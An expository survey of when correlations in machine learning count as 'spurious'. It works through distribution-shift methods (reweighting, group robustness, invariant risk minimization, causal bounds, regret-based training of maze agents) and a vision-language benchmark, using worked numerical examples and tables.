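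For example, suppose the system moves from the hospital where position matches illness for 90% of each class to one where it matches for only 20%. Half the patients at each hospital are ill. A patient is lying down, and the rest of the image gives no clue about whether the patient is ill.

| | Ill and lying down | Healthy and lying down |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in training | 45% | 5% |
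| Share of patients in deployment | 10% | 40% |
| Model's estimate for this patient | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.9 × 10/45 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 40/5 = 0.8 |

The unadjusted system gives a 90% chance of illness and the adjusted one gives 20%, which is correct at the new hospital. A system that ignored position would give 50%. Position is still useful once the system is adjusted for the reversal, though slightly less so, because reading it the opposite way is right for 80% of patients, while the original reading was right for 90% at the first hospital.

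The program estimates the new shares from unlabelled images. It starts with the training shares, estimates the probabilities for every new image, averages them to get new shares, and repeats this until the shares stop changing.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on coloured handwritten digits and on chest X-rays while varying the correlation in the test data. The unadjusted model got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Models designed to ignore the proxy performed about the same throughout. The adjusted models did better than these models, especially when the correlation was strong in either direction.

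These results are evidence against discarding a feature because it is "spurious", since a correlation can fail in deployment and still be worth using. The method needs training data that record the proxy, and it won't help if the images change in some other way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't settle whether using the proxy is allowed.

### With a few labelled cases

A developer may also have a small number of labelled cases from the new setting. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge helps in that situation. Its example is predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. The developer knows that one symptom will look different there but isn't sure about another. One model uses only the causes of skin cancer, and a second also uses the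 symptom the developer is unsure about. If that symptom has not changed, the model that uses it may well be more accurate.

The labelled cases can help to choose between them, but only if the models differ enough. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that the gap in average squared error between the best candidate and the others must be at least of the order of

log(number of candidates) / number of labelled cases

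Their procedure can match the best candidate when the gap is above that level, given enough training data and a limited shift in the features. No procedure can reliably do so when the gap is smaller. The obvious method, picking whichever candidate does best on the labelled cases, may need a much larger gap, on the order of one over the square root of the number of cases.

Large shifts create large gaps between the candidate models, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different. When a correlation has barely changed, the developer may be unable to tell which model is better, but the models are then nearly equal, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. The proofs cover only linear models, so they indicate the kind of situation in which causal knowledge helps, but not how to build an X-ray classifier.

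### Losses in small groups

Most of these comparisons use average accuracy, which can rise while the system gets much worse for some people. Khani and Liang's results for the lipstick task show this clearly:

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with proxy | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
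| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

The proxy helps the people for whom earrings and lipstick go together and harms the others. People who wear only earrings lose almost 26 percentage points, but they are so few that this lowers the overall average by less than one point. The correlation holds in the test data as a whole, so it is not spurious by the deployment criterion.

Removing a proxy can also harm a group. When Khani and Liang removed identity terms from the comments, accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing the word "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Removing one proxy can also make a model rely more on another. In the lipstick task, a model given both hair colour and earrings correctly classified 37.0% of the people who wore only earrings. Without hair colour, that figure fell to 33.3%.

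Adapting to the new correlation does not always avoid the problem. In the supplement to the 2023 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues compare their method with one that trains a model to do as well as possible on its worst group. On pictures of land birds and water birds, their method was more accurate for all four combinations of bird and background. On celebrity photographs, it was almost 99% accurate in one group but only 51% accurate in another, where the worst-group method was 87% accurate.

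## Correlations that hold in deployment but are still called spurious

Researchers often call a correlation spurious even when they expect it to hold in deployment. They object instead that the feature has no causal link to the target, that it is irrelevant to the task, that no human would use it, or that using it does social harm. Bell and Wang found all four objections in the papers they surveyed, and each conflicts with the deployment criterion in some cases.

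### No causal link

In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. A statistician would test this explanation by checking whether the correlation disappears among children of the same age. If X is foot size, Y is the reading score and C is age, the correlation that remains after accounting for age is

r(X, Y given C) = (r(X, Y) − r(X, C) × r(Y, C)) / √((1 − r(X, C)²) × (1 − r(Y, C)²))

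Suppose age correlates 0.9 with foot size and 0.8 with reading, and foot size correlates 0.72 with reading. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so foot size and reading are uncorrelated after controlling for age.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on spurious correlations in the memory of AI agents, uses a test of this kind. It counts a correlation as spurious if the correlation is statistically significant at first but indistinguishable from zero once C is taken into account, and a separate check with C held constant agrees. The second check is useful because a small sample can make a real link look like zero.

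By the deployment criterion, the link between foot size and reading is not spurious in a school that tests all ages together, because a program given only foot size would predict reading quite well there. It is spurious in a class of seven-year-olds. The causal test keeps age (C) constant, which amounts to imagining a deployment in which age does not vary and checking whether the link would hold there. Under the deployment criterion, that result matters only if age does not vary in the actual deployment.

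Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives an example from language. Each review is about pizza or sushi and is positive or negative, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how much the reviewers prefer pizza:

- positive about pizza, or negative about sushi: probability (1 + α)/4 each
- negative about pizza, or positive about sushi: probability (1 − α)/4 each

A pizza review is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 80% if α is 0.6. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review does not change whether it is positive. The word is correlated with the sentiment without affecting it, and the correlation will last as long as the reviewers' tastes stay the same.

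Eisenstein argues that the causal test and the robustness test can be reconciled because non-causal correlations are more likely to break. For example, we can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Non-causal correlations can still hold in deployment, however. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 prediction tasks, models that used all the features, including the non-causal ones, did best in both the original and the new settings.

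Correlations alone are not enough to apply the causal test. Suppose reviewers write "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often. "Great" then appears in as many positive reviews as negative ones, so it doesn't correlate with sentiment, even though replacing it with "disappointing" would reverse the meaning of any review that contains it. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

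Researchers also disagree about how much causation to require. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies how to locate concepts inside neural networks, treats a feature as spuriously correlated if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. Applied literally to medicine, this definition would make smoking a spurious predictor of lung cancer, because some people who never smoked get the disease. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) recommends using only the causes of the target, which excludes symptoms even though the disease causes them. It does so because a model that relies on symptoms may fail if someone intervenes on them, for instance by giving patients a drug that lowers fever.

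### Irrelevant to the task

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Their main example is a common exercise in the field, sorting photographs of birds into land birds and waterbirds. Waterbirds do appear mostly on water, but the task is to judge the bird, and a land bird in front of a lake is still a land bird, so the background is spurious. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious by this definition.

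Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of spurious correlations:

- **World-induced** correlations exist in the world itself, like the one between waterbirds and water.
- **Sampling-induced** correlations come from the way someone collected the data. For example, every waterbird picture in a dataset might carry a photographer's signature while no land bird picture does.

If people use the program on birds as they occur in nature, the signature no longer helps classify them, but the background still does. The signature is therefore spurious by both the deployment criterion and the relevance test, while the background is spurious only by the relevance test.

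The origin of a correlation is only a rough guide to whether it will hold. The photographer's signature would keep working if the program only ever sorted that photographer's archive. A world-induced correlation can also break without any error in the data. *Spawrious* describes a hypothetical case in which two groups of animals are photographed in summer, one in eastern Russia and one in western Russia. In winter the groups migrate and swap places, which reverses the correlation between animals and landscapes.

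Steinmann and colleagues concede that a different task would reverse their verdict. If the developers wanted the program to decide by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. Their test therefore depends on the task, just as the deployment criterion depends on the deployment.

The task is often unclear as well. The training data contain pictures and labels but don't specify how the program should get from one to the other. Suppose a warden wants to count the waterbirds at one lake, where the program can always get the right answer from the background. The background is relevant if the task is only to get the count right. It is irrelevant if the program must do so by looking at the birds, which the warden may have no reason to require.

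Someone has to decide what is relevant. For *Spurious Features Everywhere*, a researcher looked through features that an image classifier had learned for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researcher marked a feature as spurious if it consistently showed an object that did not belong to the class, such as a feeder for "hummingbird". This took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. Bell and Wang point out that such judgements partly reflect the labels available. One ImageNet photograph of a person proudly holding up a fish is labelled only "tench", the species. Everything except the fish is irrelevant to that label, although the angler would be unlikely to describe the picture that way.

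### Cues no human would use

People recognise objects largely by shape, while neural networks often rely on texture, such as an animal's fur. Bell and Wang quote Geirhos and colleagues, who argue that a rule based only on texture fails to capture object recognition as humans do it. By the deployment criterion, a program that recognises cats from their fur is fine if it is only used on ordinary photographs of cats.

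This test is hard to defend as a general requirement. Bell and Wang note that some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies, so there may be no single human way to see. In medicine, developers often want a system to notice things that doctors miss. The test can also conflict with the test of relevance. A birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake will take the lake into account, so the background is a cue that humans use, even though Steinmann and colleagues call it spurious.

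### Social harm

A correlation can be stable and still do harm, as with the link between toxic comments and identity terms such as "gay". Bell and Wang describe this link as true and stable, because minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, but a filter that relies on it will also penalise harmless comments.

An image generator may cause harm without getting any fact wrong. It may produce mostly women when a user asks for a nurse and mostly men when a user asks for a CEO. Most nurses worldwide are women, and most chief executives of the largest American companies are men, but critics can still object that the pictures reinforce stereotypes. Measuring the correlation in deployment cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the pictures should reflect the world as it is.

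Some researchers object to any use of a protected trait, whether or not it does harm. In a popular dataset of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, so programs that learn to detect hair colour tend to use gender too. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected trait, although Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to do much harm.

These cases count against the permission claim, that relying on an unbroken correlation is fine, but not against the labelling claim.

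### A causal relation that fails

Conversely, the deployment criterion can classify a correlation as spurious even though it reflects a real cause. Suppose an infection makes the throat swell, and severe swelling can block the airway. In a hospital's old records, 30% of patients who arrived with severe swelling died, compared with 2% of the others. The hospital then starts giving everyone with severe swelling a drug that keeps the airway open, and deaths in that group fall to 2%. A program trained on the old records would still predict that 30% of patients with severe swelling will die.

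Swelling was killing people, and a drug now saves lives by interrupting that process. Swelling therefore no longer predicts death, so the old correlation was spurious by the deployment criterion. Most doctors would reject that description because the correlation reflected a real cause of death. Steinmann and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which A causes B, B causes C, and predicting C from A becomes unreliable once someone intervenes on B.

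Something similar happened with breast cancer. Between 15% and 25% of women with the disease have tumours with high levels of a protein called HER2, which used to mean a worse outlook. The drug trastuzumab targets this protein. Sun, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Trastuzumab Provides a Comparable Prognosis in Patients With HER2-Positive Breast Cancer*, compared 793 women who had all had a mastectomy and radiotherapy:

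| Group | Women | Alive without recurrence after five years |
|---|---|---|
| HER2-negative | 547 | 76.1% |
| HER2-positive, no trastuzumab | 110 | 61.9% |
| HER2-positive, with trastuzumab | 136 | 81.2% |

A program trained on data from the untreated women would predict a 38% risk of recurrence or death within five years for a HER2-positive patient. Among HER2-positive patients who received the drug, the actual risk was about 19%, which was not statistically significantly different from the risk among the HER2-negative women.

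The researchers did not assign the drug at random. National health insurance did not cover it at the time, and only about half of the HER2-positive women received it, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But earlier randomised trials had also found that the drug reduces recurrence and death. *Clinical characteristics and disease outcomes in ER+ breast cancer* addresses whether HER2 should still count as a sign of a poor outlook in one group of patients now that the treatment exists.

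A defender of causal features could reply that the causal relation never failed, because the program lacked one of the causes. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* assumes that the model can observe every cause of the target. If the program knew who had received trastuzumab, it could treat "HER2-positive and untreated" as a separate group, and the old risk might still apply to that group. This is a good reason not to call the correlation spurious. But if all of a developer's records predated the drug, adding treatment as a feature would not have helped, because the program could not have learned the drug's effect from patients who never received it.

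A supporter of the deployment criterion can accept the odd label, because the old correlation misleads the program's users just as a photographer's signature would. But while the developers should remove the signature from the program's inputs, they should keep the swelling as an input and add the treatment as another, because a patient who cannot take the drug is still in danger.

### Two systems that always act alike

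Suppose two agents play the original coin game. One pursues the coin and the other pursues the right-hand end of the level, but they make the same moves on every level they encounter. By the deployment criterion, nothing is wrong with the second agent. Critics say the difference still matters because we would trust the two agents differently and predict different things about them. Bell and Wang report that some researchers want a system's internal workings to be human-like, even if its outputs already match a human's.

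The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading subtle expressions on the questioner's face. He behaved like a horse that understood as long as he could see the face, but could not answer when it was hidden. Someone who knew how he did it could have predicted that he would fail if the questioner stood behind a screen.

The reply is that any case with a chance of occurring already belongs to the deployment distribution. If a questioner might use a screen, then Hans and a horse that understands the questions act differently on some deployed inputs, and the criterion already counts that difference. If there is no chance of a screen, the difference will never affect anyone's results.

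The reply is sound, but it makes the criterion much stricter, because almost any correlation has some chance of failing. Suppose the coin has a one-in-a-million chance of being somewhere else in each level. The two agents will probably make the same moves for thousands of levels, but over a million levels there is a 63% chance that the coin will be somewhere else in at least one of them. On a strict reading the correlation is then spurious, and the permission claim permits almost nothing. A developer can avoid this by ignoring changes below some margin, but then two agents can count as equivalent and still differ in a rare and perhaps serious case.

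The critics' point about trust also holds. A user doesn't know the deployment distribution and has seen the agent play only some of the levels. Knowing which feature the agent pursues helps the user predict which unseen levels it would fail on. The agent's inner workings are therefore useful evidence of how it will behave, even if only its behaviour ultimately matters.

The reply also doesn't cover changes to the system itself. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared pairs of small neural networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which drew a skull, came from a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites over many generations. The researchers then trained another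 network, by the standard method, to copy the skull.

The two skulls look identical. When the researchers changed single connections in the bred network, the skull changed in orderly ways, such as opening its mouth wider or winking. In the trained network, such changes only distorted the picture. This difference appears only when someone modifies the network, and no input could have revealed it, so adding rare cases to the deployment distribution would not help.

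Kumar and colleagues argue that a badly organised network will also be worse at learning new things, which would matter to a developer who plans to retrain or reuse a system. Their evidence comes from a few simple pictures, and they present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. The experiment is also only an analogy for the two agents, because neither network relies on a proxy.

A person may also care about the grounds for a decision. Two banks might make the same decision about every applicant, one by looking at income and the other at ethnicity, in a town where income and ethnicity are perfectly correlated. The effects on applicants are identical, so an objection based only on harmful effects applies equally to both banks. Someone who thinks that only the second bank wrongs its applicants must believe that applicants have a claim to be judged on certain grounds. The deployment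 criterion cannot support or refute that belief.

### How much of the dispute is about the word

One way to test whether people disagree only about the word "spurious" is to stop using it and see whether they still want different systems. In the throat-swelling case they would not, because both sides agree that the swelling was dangerous, that the old program now gives wrong predictions, and that the developers should retrain it with the treatment included. They disagree only about what to call the old correlation. The same is true of foot size and reading, since both sides expect the correlation to hold across the whole school and to vanish within a single year group.

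The waterbirds example is a mixed case. If everyone is certain that the program will stay at one lake, the warden seems to gain little from a program that ignores the water. People who still object are usually thinking of other places where someone might use it, so they disagree about where it is likely to be used, which is a question of fact.

The disagreement about nurses and banks would remain even if both sides stopped using the word "spurious". They could agree on every past and future correlation, and one side would still release a system that the other would forbid, because they disagree about what to require of it.

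Using one word for all these faults may lead a developer to choose a test designed for a different requirement. Bell and Wang warn that, for this reason, research on spurious correlations does not always lead to progress in real applications. A test with land birds on water and waterbirds on land measures whether a program relies on the bird rather than the background. The warden needs to know how many birds the program gets right at the lake, and the program that does best on that test may not do best there.

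## When the deployment conditions are unknown

The warden in the waterbird example knows that the program will stay at one lake. Most developers know less about where people will use their systems. The deployment criterion depends on future conditions, but developers have to decide during training whether to let a system rely on a proxy.

Bell and Wang found that researchers who appeal to generalization seldom specify a deployment distribution. Some ask for success under "natural distribution shifts" or in "real world scenarios", but someone still has to decide which test data fits those phrases. A correlation may hold in photographs from another city but fail in photographs from another continent, and either set could count as a natural shift.

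Developers have to choose which deployment conditions to test, because no correlation would hold under every possible condition. Bell and Wang relay a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2022) that people with different interests, including the developers and the intended users, should define the tests.

In an early example from medicine, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that the networks' performance varied across three American hospitals. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions showed that a network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, which helped the network predict how common the disease was at each hospital.

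Suppose 30% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and 2% of those from another. A program trained on both sets can learn from the token alone that a patient at the first hospital is 15 times as likely to have pneumonia, without looking at the lungs. The token would still be useful on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, where the technicians have their own habits, its position could be uninformative or misleading. The developers therefore can't say whether the token is spurious by the deployment criterion until they know which hospitals will use the program.

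### Choosing between two models

Suppose the developers have two models. One uses a proxy and is right 95% of the time if the correlation holds in deployment, but only 55% of the time if it doesn't. The other uses only the signs of the disease itself and is right 88% of the time either way.

If the developers can put a chance q on the correlation breaking, they can compare expected accuracy. The proxy model's is

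0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.55 × q = 0.95 − 0.40q

This is higher than 0.88 as long as q is below 0.07 / 0.40 = 17.5%.

Developers who have no idea what q is can compare models by their worst case instead, using one of two common measures. Worst-case accuracy is a model's lowest score across the possible deployments. Worst-case regret is the largest gap, across those deployments, between the model's score and the score of the best available model for that deployment.

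| Model | Correlation holds | Correlation breaks | Lowest accuracy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the proxy | 95% | 55% | 55% | 33 points |
| Ignores the proxy | 88% | 88% | 88% | 7 points |

Both rules select the model that ignores the proxy, but they would select different models if that model were much weaker. If it scored 60% instead of 88%, it would still have the higher worst-case accuracy, by 60% to 55%. But it would score 35 points lower than the proxy model if the correlation holds and only 5 points higher if the correlation breaks, so minimising worst-case regret would mean choosing the proxy model. The proxy model would also have the higher expected accuracy unless the chance of a break is above 87.5%.

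In this example, minimising worst-case regret means choosing the proxy model whenever the other model scores below 75%, the midpoint between 95% and 55%. Maximising expected accuracy leads to the same choice if the chance of a break is 50%. Maximising worst-case accuracy leads to the choice that would be right if a break were certain. A developer who uses either worst-case rule to avoid estimating the chance of a break therefore acts as if it were 50% or 100%.

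Worst-case accuracy also can't distinguish between models that have the same lowest score. Suppose the developers also consider a hospital with a faulty scanner, where both models score 50%, which is now the lowest accuracy for each. Their largest regrets are still 33 and 7 points, because regret at that hospital is zero for both.

Regret has its own weakness, because it depends on which other models are available. In the case where the second model scores 60%, we could add a third that uses the proxy in reverse and scores 20% if the correlation holds and 95% if it breaks. The best score after a break is now 95%, so the proxy model's largest regret rises from 5 points to 40. The second model's largest regret remains 35 points, and the third's is 75. Adding the third model therefore changes the rule's choice from the proxy model to the second model, even though the rule would not pick the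 third.

### Groups within the training data

To use either worst-case rule, developers need a set of possible deployment distributions that includes more than the training distribution but not every possible distribution. If people may attack the system, the set also depends on what an attacker can do.

One way to build the set is to divide the training data into groups and let their shares vary. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization, trains the model to reduce error in whichever group currently has the highest average error. In the X-ray example, the groups would be the four combinations of illness and position.

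A model's error on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of its errors on the individual groups, so it cannot exceed its error on the worst group. Minimizing the worst-group error therefore limits the error on every mixture. If 90% of ill patients in the training data were lying down, this limit also applies to hospitals where only 10% are, or none.

The method assumes that someone has identified the proxy and recorded it for each training case. It also assumes that the training data contain every combination and that the cases within each group will look the same in deployment. It does not protect against a new scanner that changes the appearance of every image.

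### Stability across environments

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with their definition of spurious correlation, does not require anyone to name the proxy, but it does need training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. It divides a model into one part that turns the input into a summary and a second part that turns the summary into a prediction. The same second part must be the best possible one for that summary in every training environment. Among the models that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the lowest total error.

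In the cows-and-camels example, a summary that includes the background fails because grass is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for the usual measures of error, a summary passes if the average value of the target, given the summary, is the same in every environment.

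The method therefore assumes that the training environments differ in ways that expose spurious correlations. If cows stood on grass equally often in both countries, a classifier that relies on the background could pass the test and still fail in a third country.

Even when the environments differ, the practical version of the method can miss the difference. The full condition is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one, that multiplying all the model's outputs by a common factor would not reduce its error in any environment. Their algorithm penalizes a model according to how much a small change in this factor would reduce that error.

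Kamath and colleagues tested the simpler condition on a stripped-down version of a common exercise with coloured handwritten digits. The target is +1 or −1. One input represents the digit's shape and another its colour, and each matches the target in a certain share of cases.

The method works in the case that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to motivate it. Shape matches the target 75% of the time, and colour matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. An ordinary model predicts from colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time in a test where colour matches the target only 10% of the time. Models trained with either the full method or the simplified one predict from shape instead.

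Kamath and colleagues then changed the numbers. Shape now matches the target 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. These are the resulting errors, measured as half the average squared difference between the output and the target:

| How often colour matches the target | Ordinary training | Full method | Simplified method |
|---|---|---|---|
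| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The simplified method does worse than ordinary training in the test. Its model outputs about 0.96 when shape and colour both point to +1, and about 0.29 when only shape does. Multiplying these outputs by a common factor would not improve them in either training environment, so the model passes the method's check even though it uses colour.

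All three models still take the sign of their answer from shape, so they give the same number of wrong answers, but their confidence differs. When colour reverses in the test, the models are right only half the time in cases where shape and colour agree, and the simplified model is most confident in these cases. That would matter to a doctor who acts on the stated probability of a disease.

These calculations use exact distributions, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure. Kamath and colleagues show that it can occur even with infinitely many training environments, and that working from samples makes it worse. They also cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who found that ordinary training performed as well as the best specialized methods on standard tests of generalization to new environments.

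### Bounds from causal knowledge

A developer may know something about which causes could change, but not enough to predict the system's accuracy. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses such knowledge to calculate how large the error could be. The developer draws a diagram of which quantities affect which others and marks the relationships that may differ in deployment. The deployment set then contains every distribution compatible with both the diagram and the training data. A program searches this set for the distribution where a given model does worst.

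One of their examples has a target that depends on ten yes-or-no causes and a hidden disturbance. A feature W reveals the disturbance almost perfectly in training but may stop doing so. Another feature, Z, usually copies the target, and the way it does so stays the same. They compared three models:

| Features the model uses | Error in the two training settings | Error in one possible deployment | Worst possible error |
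|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% | about 90% |
| The ten causes | 20% and 20% | 20% | about 20% |
| Z | 3% and 5% | 4% | about 5% |

The model with the lowest training error has the worst guarantee. The best guarantee belongs to a model that uses Z, an effect of the target, and none of the target's causes, so a developer who insisted on causal features would accept four times as much error as necessary. Z is safe here because the diagram specifies that the way it arises will not change, so this result doesn't show that effects are safe in general.

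The researchers also use the search to train models. Their program finds the deployment where the current model performs worst, generates data from that deployment, retrains the model to do well on all the data generated so far, and repeats.

On the coloured digits, the search started from a random model and produced data in which green almost always went with one label. A model trained on these data relied on colour. The next search reversed the colours, and a model trained on both datasets learned to ignore colour. Its worst possible error was about 25%, the same as for a model given only grey digits.

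Models trained by other methods had much higher worst possible errors: about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for worst-group training and 65% for invariant risk minimization. Random guessing would give 50%. Jalaldoust and colleagues warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because only their method had access to the causal diagram. Worst-group training also depends on how the groups are defined. Colour matched the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of the other, so if each training set counts as one group, every mixture of the two still favours relying on colour.

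The bound is reliable only if the diagram is correct. If the developer marks colour as the only thing that can change, but deployment also brings a new kind of handwriting, the true error may exceed the bound. Collecting more data from the same training settings would not fix this, because those data cannot show which relationships will change elsewhere.

### Training against the largest regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the regret rule to agents that play games. Their deployment set is all mixtures of the levels a game allows. During training, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent runs to the corner of a maze when the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, so the adversary gives it more levels of that kind.

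They prove a guarantee for the ideal version of this method. If an agent's largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value, its average score in any deployment made up of the game's levels is within ε of the best possible. This holds because, when agents can see the whole level, some agent could play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable largest regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the deployment. By contrast, under their result for ordinary training, described earlier, an agent can do almost perfectly in training and very badly in deployment.

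The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot tell which level it is in. If two levels look the same but require different moves, no agent can act optimally in both.

The researchers tested three games in which a mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 squares. In one, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In another, it usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game, in which the agent may waste time collecting keys it doesn't need. Between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels distinguished the proxy from the target, with 0% and 100% included for comparison. The researchers then tested the agents on levels that distinguish the two.

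The experiments compared ordinary training on random levels with two kinds of adversary. The simpler one stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and replays them. The more advanced one also creates new levels by making small changes to the stored ones. Each adversary had either the exact best score for a level, which a separate program calculated, or an estimate based on the highest score the agent had achieved there.

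- In the corner game, where ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels, all the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.
- The advanced adversary with exact scores was highly robust in all three games at every share above zero, which includes one distinguishing level in 100,000.
- In the keys-and-chests game, the advanced adversary with estimated scores did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high score there by chance, and the adversary underestimates what was possible.

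The regret-based methods took almost twice as long to run, about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese games. But running ordinary training for longer did not achieve the same result. In the dish game, it prevented less misgeneralization in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

The same researchers also tried an adversary that picks the levels with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret. As with the faulty scanner in the X-ray example, no agent can do well on some mazes, because walls cut off the cheese. For most training shares, about 80% of the levels this adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. An agent learns nothing from a maze where no move can earn a reward, and agents trained with this adversary performed badly even on ordinary levels.

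Regret-based training still depends on the levels and reward that the developers provide. When the training set contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if it could create them by changing existing levels, for instance by moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. A developer with a simulator can often meet both conditions, but one with only a fixed set of hospital records cannot generate records for the kinds of patients missing from it.

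### When nobody can list the proxies

These methods require someone to supply the groups, environments, causal diagram or levels. This is much harder to do for a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, because developers train it on huge collections of images and text from the web and users can ask it about almost anything.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for proxies by examining a model's mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked it which errors a spurious correlation might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of the errors it picked. In one kind of error, a model shown a person with an umbrella in visible sunshine answers that it is raining.

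To check the explanations, the researchers generated, for each question, ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 correlations, which form the SpuriVerse test.

They tested fifteen models from 2025 and earlier. The best score on the 124 original questions was 37.9%, while guessing would have given 40.7%. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

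Comparing the scores with guessing exaggerates the problem, because the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on them. The best model scored 51.5% on the generated pictures, which avoid some of this selection. The other models' low scores on the original questions suggest that different models rely on many of the same cues.

Warning a model about spurious features helped somewhat. With such a warning, GPT-4o's score on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Further training had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7b, a smaller model, on generated pictures with misleading features, then tested it on correlations that it had not seen in that training:

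| Version of the model | Questions with a misleading feature | Randomly chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Trained on misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Trained on misleading pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The improvement on unseen correlations is encouraging for developers who can't list every proxy in advance. But the model also got worse at ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may rely on shortcuts for part of their usual performance.

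A developer who has to choose between the first two versions faces the same problem as with the two X-ray models. If q is the share of questions with a misleading feature, their expected accuracies are

- no further training: 81.2 − 46.0q
- trained on misleading pictures: 67.2 + 11.2q

These are equal when q is about 24%. Under both worst-case rules, the better choice is the version trained on misleading pictures. Its lowest score is 67.2%, compared with 35.2% for the other version, and its largest regret is 14 points, compared with 43.

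In the original collection, reviewers attributed only 194 of the 55,911 answers, about 0.3%, to a misleading feature. That is probably an underestimate, since GPT-4o did the first screening of its own mistakes, and another model may be misled by different questions. But the true share would have to be about 70 times the reported share to reach the break-even point. For users whose questions resemble that collection, the extra training would probably reduce the number of correct answers. It could still be worthwhile for users who often photograph unusual scenes, or for whom a mistake about such a scene is especially serious.

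## When deployment changes over time or responds to the system

The deployment distributions compared so far might be unknown, but they stayed the same while the system was in use, whereas real ones often change. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* gives the example of the European Union, where a refugee crisis and internal migration have changed the non-native population within a few years. *Prediction without intervention*, an article on models that predict missed medical appointments, warns that behavioural signals drift quickly.

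*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for hospital laboratories, reports that Vela and colleagues examined 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields and found that performance got worse over time in 91% of them. The review adds that the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will get worse.

### The criterion needs a period

Suppose a model that uses a proxy gets 95% of cases right in its first month, then loses one percentage point each month because the correlation is weakening. A second model ignores the proxy and gets 88% right every month. The proxy model's accuracy in month n is (96 − n)%, so it is more accurate than the second model through month 7, equally accurate in month 8, and less accurate from month 9. Its average accuracy over the first n months is (95 − (n − 1)/2)%.

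| Length of use | Proxy model, last month | Proxy model, average | Other model, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 89% | 92.0% | 88% |
| 12 months | 84% | 89.5% | 88% |
| 15 months | 81% | 88.0% | 88% |
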